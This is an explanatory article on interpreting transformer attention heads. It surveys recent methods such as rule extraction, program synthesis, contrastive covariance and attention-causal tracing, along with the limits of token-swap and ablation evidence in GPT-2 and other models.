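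The same heads seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23, where the query holds a feature for numbers that go up in fives. So a swap from "yellow" to "red" changes these heads' attention only because of the other word, "banana". If that word were "tomato", the same swap ought to have the opposite effect.

### Competing tokens and written rules

A list of matching features leaves out the tokens that draw attention away. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) looked for such tokens systematically in GPT-2 small. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of every head, then searched for rules that predict when each output feature is active. They considered 10,000 pairs of a key feature and a query feature for each output feature. The simplest rules have the form "If … then", meaning the feature is active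 at "then" when "If" appeared earlier.

About a hundred such rules described most features well, though less well in later layers. This result may overstate how well the rules work, because the test only checked whether they could separate each feature's 100 strongest examples from 100 examples where the feature was inactive. It left out weak or borderline cases, where a rule is most likely to fail.

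Friedman and colleagues also found many absence rules. One first-layer feature is active at the end of web addresses, when "com" follows "://". If "twitter" appears in the text, it draws attention away from "://" and the feature weakens. To test this kind of competition, they added one to four copies of a competing token to the start of texts that activated first-layer features. On average, each feature's activation fell further as they added more copies.

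In a sweep, a fall in attention to "suddenly" could mean that its key no longer matches or that the replacement token draws more attention. Recording the raw scores as well as the weights distinguishes the two. Some heads also appear to respond to how many times a token has occurred. One feature from L0H10 is more active when "games" has appeared several times, so a single swap would change its activation only partly.

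The clearest way to state a rule is as a program that anyone can run on new text. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had a language model look at each head's attention patterns on simple stories and write Python code to reproduce them. They scored each program by its overlap with the real attention weights $A$:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}$$

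where $\hat A$ is the program's prediction. With the best program for each of GPT-2 small's heads, the average was 69%. For 95.8% of the heads, the best program was one that the language model had written for a different head, so a description made from a head's own examples is usually not the best one available.

A program can overlap closely with a head's attention pattern and still miss the behaviour that a token swap would test. Many GPT-2 heads put most of their attention on the first token of the text. If a head puts 90% there and the other 10% on a meaningful match, a program that always chooses the first token scores 0.9/1.1, or 82%, and predicts that no swap later in the text will change anything. Hayes and colleagues partly address this by replacing heads in the model with the programs. In TinyLlama, a small open model, this did no better than deleting the heads until about a quarter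 of them had been replaced. Hayes and colleagues suspect that the first heads replaced mostly put their attention where it has little effect. Running the programs on minimal pairs would be a stricter test, because a correct program has to predict the change as well as the usual pattern.

### Why two different features can give the same key

One of Haiku's heads attends to the correct option in a multiple-choice question. Kamath and colleagues found that a "correct answer" feature on the key side drives this attention. Adding the feature to a wrong option, and removing it from the right one, changed which option the model chose.

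Luger and colleagues then looked at the same head on ordinary text and found no multiple-choice questions among its strongest examples. The head also attends to relevant content in sentiment classification and in conversations between two speakers, using a different set of features for each. They projected the "correct answer" feature and other features through the head's key weights and found that the ones closest to "correct answer" marked other kinds of relevant content. These features were almost orthogonal to "correct answer" in the residual stream but pointed in nearly the same direction after the projection. In the line-width head, by contrast, the features that matched a year feature most strongly were all about years.

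Two features give the same key when the key map sends their difference to zero. For example, suppose the features are $f = (1, 0)$ and $g = (0, 1)$, which are perpendicular, and the key is the sum of a vector's two coordinates. Both features give a key of 1, while a vector with neither feature gives 0.

So replacing $f$ with $g$ changes the stream a lot but leaves the key unchanged, and Murphy's retained fraction for the swap would be zero. Yet the head responds strongly to both features, because they belong to the same class. To distinguish this head from one that ignores both, we need a third text that contains neither feature, and sweeping many tokens is the natural way to find out how large the class is. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this head does one general job, attending to content that the model is about to reproduce, but they have no description of it precise enough to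 test on every example.

### Finding the directions that carry a chosen contrast

Features from a sparse autoencoder are a ready-made vocabulary, and a head may not divide the world in the same way. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, need no autoencoder. They start from a contrast that the researcher chooses and find the directions in a head's queries and keys that carry it. The method has four steps:

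1. Collect many queries $q$. For each, take a key $k^+$ that matches it on the chosen property and a key $k^-$ that does not, with everything else as equal as possible.
2. Multiply each query by its key to make a square table, $q\,k^\top$, and average the tables separately for matching and non-matching keys.
3. Subtract one average from the other: $\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q\,k^{+\top}] - \mathbb{E}[q\,k^{-\top}]$.
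4. Apply a singular value decomposition, $\Delta C = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$. The vectors $u_i$ are directions in the query and the $v_i$ are the corresponding directions in the key.

The subtraction removes whatever the two conditions share. Let a query be $(z, w)$, where $z$ and $w$ are each +1 or −1 at random. A matching key is $(z, w)$ and a non-matching one is $(-z, w)$. The average tables are

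$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta C = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The head matches on both numbers, but only the first is left. The count of singular values that together hold 99% of the squared size of $\Delta C$ estimates how many dimensions the property takes up.

Lee and colleagues first tried this on single heads that they had trained to match two hidden properties, each with a known number of dimensions. The method recovered those numbers when the head had enough dimensions to represent both properties separately. When it had too few, the head represented them in overlapping directions and the estimates were wrong. This could be a problem for a head like L5H5, which has 64 dimensions to distinguish thousands of previous tokens.

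In Llama 3.1 8B, they studied heads that, given a list of items and a category such as fruit, attend to the items in that category. They needed one direction for each of five categories. They then swapped two items' keys only within the five-dimensional space these directions span. Much of the attention moved from, say, a fruit to an animal. Swapping within a random five-dimensional space did not have this effect. Some attention stayed on the fruit, so the heads also match something the five directions don't capture.

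A second experiment used token swaps directly. Its prompts list nine objects and their boxes, then ask something like "Which box is the jam in?". A head could find the box by the object's name or by its position in the list. To isolate the name, Lee and colleagues replaced the object in a copy of each prompt, for example "jam" with "pen", and compared the keys at the box in the two versions. To isolate the position, they kept the object in the question the same and shuffled the list. The name took up nine or ten dimensions and the position two or three. Exchanging either the name or the position part of the keys moved some of the attention to another box, and exchanging both moved most of it.

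The algebra gives one more useful number. Because $q \cdot k$ is the sum of the diagonal entries of $q\,k^\top$, the average difference in score between matching and non-matching keys is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_i \sigma_i\, (u_i \cdot v_i)$$

A direction in the key can therefore vary with the query, and have a large $\sigma_i$, without affecting the score, if $u_i$ and $v_i$ are perpendicular. To settle what L5H8 does, one could repeat Murphy's nouns later in each text, take the query at the repeat, and compare the keys at the word after the first noun in the original and swapped texts. The terms in this sum should be positive if L5H8 performs weak induction, and close to zero, even where $\sigma_i$ is large, if its key merely contains the noun.

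### Explaining one attention weight without a second text

The researcher still has to think of the contrast, so someone who never thought to compare a country with its own cities would not find same-set suppression this way. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, start instead from one head that attends from one token to another in one text. They look for the smallest sets of earlier components and directions such that the head would not have attended there if those components had not written in those directions.

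The candidate directions come from the weights. A singular value decomposition of the QK matrix writes the score between a query position with stream vector $x$ and a key position with stream vector $y$ as

$$s = \sum_k (x \cdot u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k \cdot y)$$

with one term for each pair of directions that the head compares. Using these as candidates assumes that they line up with the features the model actually uses. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) studies this assumption, partly by training a head to attend when particular pairs of features are present. The assumption is probably weakest for heads that pack more features than they have dimensions, because singular vectors are always perpendicular and crowded features cannot be.

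Franco and Crovella first replaced softmax with a simpler linear measure, the score of the attended token minus the average score of the others. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) describes an improved version that uses the real attention weight. It treats every combination of an earlier component and a direction as a candidate, about 7,500 on the query side for L9H9 in GPT-2 small. It ranks the candidates by their estimated effect on the weight, then removes them one at a time, recomputing the attention after each, until the weight falls below a threshold. It then repeats the procedure on the heads it finds, tracing a circuit back through the model. For the sentences about Mary and John, the new version cut the average number of connections in GPT-2 small's circuit from 639 to 154.

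The whole trace needs one run of the model and no swapped text, but it still compares the original stream with the stream after some contributions are deleted. This deletion is a kind of zeroing, so the doubts about zeros as a baseline apply here too, although Franco and colleagues report that the removals barely change the stream as a whole.

The method also doesn't show which tokens a direction responds to. To find out, Franco and colleagues collect texts in which the direction is strongly active and ask a language model to describe what they have in common. They then test whether the description fits those texts better than random ones. By this test, 63% of the directions in GPT-2 small were interpretable, 50% in Pythia 160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B. They call these descriptions suggestive. A sweep over many tokens would be a good way to check a description.

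| | Contrastive covariance | Attention-causal communication |
|---|---|---|
| What the researcher supplies | Many texts and a contrast | One text, one attention weight and a threshold |
| What comes out | Directions in the query and key that carry the contrast | Earlier components, and the directions they write in, that the attention depends on |
| Distinctions nobody thought of | Stay hidden in the unexplained part of the score | Can appear, but need a description afterwards |
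| Where the information came from | Not shown | Shown, except that the trace does not continue back through MLPs |
| Scope | An average over the chosen texts | One text at a time |

The difference in scope matters for L9H9, one of the heads that copy the name into the answer. Franco and colleagues traced it in sentences where the answer is the second name, such as "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", and in sentences where the answer is the first name. When the answer was the second name, four earlier heads marked "Kelly" with a signal that the language model described as "second item in a parallel pair", and L9H9 matched on it. When the answer was the first name, L9H9 relied on vaguer signals about repeated structure, and its combined query-side input pointed partly in the opposite direction.

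Trying hundreds of names in the Jack and Kelly sentence would not reveal this, because every version would keep the same order. Contrastive covariance would find it only if the researcher compared the two orders, and averaging over both could make two different rules look like one.

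## What a sensitive head does not prove

A token swap alone does not show that a head uses the noun, even when the head's key keeps an unusually large share of the difference between "stranger" and "visitor". Nor does it show that no other head does the same job, that the heads that did not respond can be dismissed, or that other models work the same way. Recent experiments have found cases where each of these conclusions is false.

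### Reading a distinction is not using it

One way to express the gap between having information and using it is a ratio. Let $V$ be the right answer to a question, $H$ the model's internal state just before it answers, and $Y$ the answer it gives. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) defines the routing efficiency as

$$\eta = \frac{I(V;Y)}{I(V;H)}$$

where the mutual information $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If there are four equally likely answers and the state always identifies the right one, the state holds 2 bits about the answer. If the model's output reveals only half a bit, the efficiency is 0.25. The retained fraction belongs with the denominator, since it measures what a head could use.

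Tokens can contain information that has no effect on the model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision transformers that count objects. In the last layer, a simple classifier could read the count from the tokens that cover the objects, but replacing those tokens no longer changed the model's answer.

Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, found a similar gap in language. They studied Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that picks one of several options in a single pass. Each option has a name, such as "billing", and a sentence describing it. The model computes each option's score at a marker token in front of the option. To test whether the model follows the name or the description, they moved each name to another option's description. On 320 such questions, their fine-tuned Laya picked the option with the right name and the wrong description 66.9%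 of the time.

In Laya, how much a head attends from a marker to its option's name was a poor guide to the head's effect on the answer. In 21 of the model's 448 heads, more than 30% of the marker's attention goes to the name, and in L16H1 74.8% does. Khan and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average, one head at a time, and measured how much the lead of the option with the right name shrank. The rank correlation between a head's attention to the name and this effect was 0.01, with an interval of −0.08 to 0.11. Attention was a better guide to layers. When they blocked attention from markers to names in windows of four layers, the correlation was 0.73, though it rests on only 13 overlapping windows.

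The heads use the name together, despite the correlation of 0.01. Blocking those attention links in every head of layers 14 to 17 cut the share of name-based answers from 66.9% to 16.2%, while accuracy on the original questions stayed at 90%. Removing any one head changed the share by at most 8.8 points, so single-head effects are small and hard to rank. The test also ranked heads by attention weight, which is a different measure from the share of a difference that a key retains. The result is still a reason not to choose the important heads by attention weight.

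Another version of Laya was trained on extra examples that placed names beside the wrong descriptions. It followed the name only 11.2% of the time. When Khan and colleagues blocked attention from markers to *descriptions* in layers 14 to 17, that rate rose to 55.9%. The model still used the names, but the descriptions outweighed them. A token swap would probably find heads in this model that respond to a changed name, even though the name rarely decides the answer.

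In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) corrupted Wikipedia passages by either replacing about 30% of the tokens at random or shuffling a stretch of that length. For each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, they measured how much more evenly the head's attention spread after the corruption, and how much of the lost prediction quality returned when they put the head's original output back into the corrupted run. The table shows each measurement's rank correlation with four scores for known kinds of head.

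| Score | Attention spread, tokens replaced | Prediction recovered, tokens replaced | Attention spread, tokens shuffled | Prediction recovered, tokens shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −0.467 | 0.147 | −0.670 | −0.011 |
| Duplicate-token | 0.218 | 0.163 | 0.559 | 0.247 |
| Induction | 0.571 | −0.153 | 0.609 | −0.017 |
| Copying | 0.134 | 0.736 | 0.248 | 0.603 |

Attention was disturbed most in heads with high induction scores, but restoring their outputs helped no more than restoring other heads' outputs. The copying score, which depends only on the OV circuit, best predicted recovery, even after Chan and colleagues controlled for each head's layer and the size of its OV matrix. They describe these results as associations that do not show a causal role for copying, because heads that copy may have more influence on the output in general.

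To support a claim that a model uses some information, a researcher has to change that information and check whether later computation changes as expected, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends. For an attention head, this means replacing only the query, key or value input that changed when the tokens were swapped. This test is needed because the fraction of the token difference that an input retains doesn't measure how strongly the head weighs what is retained.

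### Other heads may do the same work

A head that passes that test may still be one of several heads doing the same thing. According to the decomposition in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the pieces of the query and key weights behind previous-token attention in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters span several heads. Most researchers would call one of these, L1H1, the model's previous-token head, because it places about 60% of its attention on the previous token. One query piece, which matters on 96.7% of tokens, combines with a key piece that matters on 99.8%. Removing that query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them, while removing any other query piece made no visible difference.

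Heads that attend to the previous token may still each carry a different part of the information about it. The weak evidence for this is that their OV circuits read parts of the residual stream that overlap about as much as random subspaces would, or slightly less. If they do carry different parts, a head whose value keeps the difference between "stranger" and "visitor" could be the only one that passes it on, even though many heads attend to the word. Measuring the values of all those heads would show whether it is.

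Removing one head to see whether it matters can also mislead, because other heads can make up for the loss. In GPT-2 small, three heads are mainly responsible for copying "Mary" into the answer in the sentences about Mary and John. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three lowers the margin between the right and the wrong name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well has 1.9 times the effect of the separate removals added together.

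Gong and colleagues find such backups by measuring the effect of removing each head, both in the intact model and with the three main heads already removed, and ranking heads by how much the effect grows. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means the ranking perfectly separates the eight known backups from all other heads. Their method scored 0.941, against 0.665 for the best method they tried that uses only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the three main heads.

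Larger models compensate too. After ten retrieval heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits, according to *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026). Just over half of this (0.51) came from heads and MLPs other than the copy-suppression heads, which lower the logits of tokens the model already predicts.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that anything takes over in these cases. They argue that some components oppose others all the time, so that removing a component also removes what its opponent was pushing against. To test this, they set a component's activation to a range of values between and beyond its values in two matched texts. If $m$ is the midpoint of the two values and $\Delta$ the second minus the first, setting the activation to $v$ gives a dose of

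$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

The dose is +1 for the first text's value and −1 for the second's. In four open models judging whether statements were true, 68 of 81 later components changed their contribution in proportion to the dose. Of these, 52 counteracted the component that Ahmad and colleagues had changed, and 16 reinforced it. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the sentences about Mary and John also responded in proportion to the dose, and all seven counteracted the change. Some heads may still switch on only when others fail, because the other three GPT-2 heads did not respond proportionally and the four larger models were tested on only one kind of question.

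Their formula gives a practical reason to prefer token swaps to zeroing. Using the value from the other text always gives a dose of −1, but the dose from zeroing depends on the pair. If an activation is 3 for "stranger" and 1 for "visitor", zeroing it gives a dose of −2. If the two values are 3 and 2.8, zeroing gives a dose of −29. Ahmad and colleagues found that the proportional rule holds only between +1 and −1, so a large dose can produce effects that would never occur in ordinary text.

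Whichever account is right, one should test a head both with its likely partners in place and with them removed, because a group of heads can matter even when single heads do not. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) sorted heads into communities by how closely one head's output matches what another reads. Removing a community that included all five strong induction heads reduced the model's ability to copy from earlier text by 94.7%.

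A component can even be unnecessary on one text of a minimal pair and necessary on the other. One prompt lists a peach, an orange, a grape and a mango, then counts off the peach, the orange and the grape. Qwen1.5-1.8B, a small open model, answers "Mango". If the count names the mango instead of the orange, the model answers "Orange". Removing all 16 attention heads in layer 12 left 92.6% of the model's preference for "Mango" on the first prompt, but cut its preference for "Orange" on the second from 10.72 logits to almost nothing.

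The first prompt counts the fruits in the order of the list, so the model can probably find the answer by copying the word that followed "Grape and". This shortcut gives the wrong answer on the second prompt, where the model seems to need layer 12 to work out which fruit is missing. The result comes from one pair of prompts, but it is a good reason to test removing a head on both prompts before calling it unnecessary.

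### An insensitive head may still matter

A head that shows no response to a swapped noun may respond to something else. L1H1 in the four-layer model also attends to earlier punctuation, brackets and line breaks, through a different key piece that matters on 16% of tokens. Replacing one noun with another would not change that key piece, but replacing a comma with a word could. Such mixtures seem to be normal. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) sorts the attention of each head into twelve operations, such as reading the previous token or continuing a repeated sequence. After excluding attention to tokens that heads do not really read, the largest single operation accounted for less than a quarter of the remaining attention in the median head. We therefore learn little about most of what a typical head does from a swap that tests one operation.

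Random replacements can also miss the tokens that matter most. In a second experiment, Chan and colleagues searched for harmful replacements. At each position they used the gradient to shortlist 50 tokens, tried each one, and kept the worst. With up to 30% of tokens changed, GPT-2 small's average prediction loss rose from 3.92 to 11.03, compared with 8.52 for random tokens at the same positions. A researcher could adapt this search to a head by using the gradient to shortlist the tokens likely to change the head's key most, then running the model on each. If even these leave the key almost unchanged, the negative result is much stronger than one from random nouns.

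Some heads have a much larger effect together than alone. Replacing L12H4's output on the second fruit prompt with its output on the first closed 17.2% of the gap between the two results, and replacing L12H9's output alone did the same. Replacing both outputs closed 74.8%. Effects can also combine within a single head, where the effect of a new key depends on the query, or across positions, as when a head averages many weak differences into a clear one.

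Gong and colleagues prove that testing the intact model can miss a backup head. They construct a case in which a backup head and a useless head have the same output and the same gradient, and removing either one has no effect. Only removing the main heads distinguishes them. The counting models had a milder version of this problem. In their middle layers, a simple classifier could recover little about the count from the object tokens, but replacing those tokens changed the answer.

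A researcher can rule out some of these possibilities by varying the kind of token, the position and the surrounding text, and by repeating the test with likely partners removed. A third text also helps, in case the head puts both tokens in the same class.

### Other texts and other models

Findings from one set of prompts often weaken on another. Khan and colleagues ranked Laya's heads on questions about departments and topics, then tested the ranking on questions about hardware failures and sentiment. The unmodified model followed the name on 75.0% of the new questions. Removing the ten highest-ranked heads lowered this to 66.9%, compared with 73.6% for ten random heads. Removing the top 80 lowered it to 29.4%, but also lowered accuracy on the original questions from 90.3% to 41.9%, so these heads do much more than read names. The results for layers generalized far better than those for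 heads. Blocking attention to names in layers 14 to 17 lowered the rate of following the name on the new questions to 19.4%.

Newer models also differ from GPT-2 in ways that affect the measurements. Many use rotary positions, which rotate the key relative to the query by an amount that depends on the distance $t$ between the two tokens:

$$s = \frac{q^\top R_t\, k}{\sqrt d}$$

Suppose the query is (1, 0), a token swap changes the key by (0, 1), and the rotation is 90 degrees per position. Before scaling, the swap changes the score by −1 at a distance of one position, by 0 at two and by +1 at three. The retained fraction is the same in every case, because a known rotation loses no information. In the four-layer model, which uses rotary positions, some pairs of query and key pieces match strongly at short distances and weakly or negatively at longer ones. A test on such a model should place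 the query at several distances from the changed key.

Many models also share keys and values between heads. Llama 3 8B has 32 heads in each layer but only eight sets of keys and values, so four heads use each set. All four would keep the same share of a difference in their keys, and they differ only in their queries and output matrices. To test one of these heads by replacement, a researcher has to change the shared key only where that head computes its scores.

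The four larger models in the study by Ahmad and colleagues normalise the stream by dividing by the root mean square of its entries, without subtracting their mean. Adding the same number to every entry therefore changes the input to these models' heads, though it doesn't change the input to GPT-2's. Murphy's noisy reads should work on these models with small changes to the geometry, but Murphy tried them only on GPT-2 small and a vision transformer.

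The chance level also depends on the model. Each head in Pythia-6.9B reads one thirty-second of the stream's dimensions, so a random projection would keep about 3% of a difference. A key that kept 8% would be near chance in GPT-2 small but more than twice the chance level in Pythia.

At least some of the structure Murphy found probably exists in larger models. Wang used the weights to pick out two directions in the residual stream that many heads share. Deleting them removed 82–96% of the ability to continue repeated sequences in six models, from 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. This is evidence of a common mechanism for induction, but not much evidence about which head registers which noun. Chan and colleagues tested predictions in Qwen2.5 models as well as GPT-2, but studied heads only in GPT-2. They describe explanations based on rotary positions or shared keys and values as untested.

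It is still uncertain whether each head has the same function in Murphy's noise-trained copy of GPT-2 small as in the original. Khan and colleagues compared head effects across versions of Laya and found a rank correlation of 0.51 between their fine-tuned version and the released model, and 0.65 between two versions fine-tuned in the same way on different sets of questions. Two versions trained with misplaced names had correlations of 0.04 and 0.05 with the main fine-tuned version, but they rarely followed names, so there was little effect to rank. Layers 14 to 17 were still the most important window in four of the five versions. Fine-tuning may thus keep a function in the same layers while changing which heads perform it.

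Murphy's training had a different aim, to reproduce the original's predictions despite the noise, so these correlations are only a rough guide. The best evidence that the results carry over to the unmodified GPT-2 small is that they match its known induction heads, but this supports the results for L5H8 and L4H7 much less. One could check whether the same heads stand out in the original model's states, and then replace their keys in that model. Training a second noisy copy with another budget would show how much the ranking depends on one training run.

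### What to report with a claim of sensitivity

- State which tokens were swapped, in how many texts, at which position, and which input of the head changed. Keep some texts out of the search for heads and report the results on them separately.
- Give both the distance at the read and the retained fraction, next to the chance level for that model and the results for other heads in the same layer.
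- Report what happens when only that input changes, from the attention score through to the prediction. For a key, use real queries, at several distances if the model uses rotary positions.
- Repeat the test on both texts of the pair, with likely partner heads in place and with them removed.
- Include a same-answer swap, if the text has a right answer, and one drastic swap.
- Say whether the model is the original or a modified copy, and which results also hold in the original.
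- Write down the expected result before running the test. Khan and colleagues did this for twelve predictions, and nine turned out to be wrong. They had expected Laya to read option names in the first third of its layers, and found that it did so in the middle.
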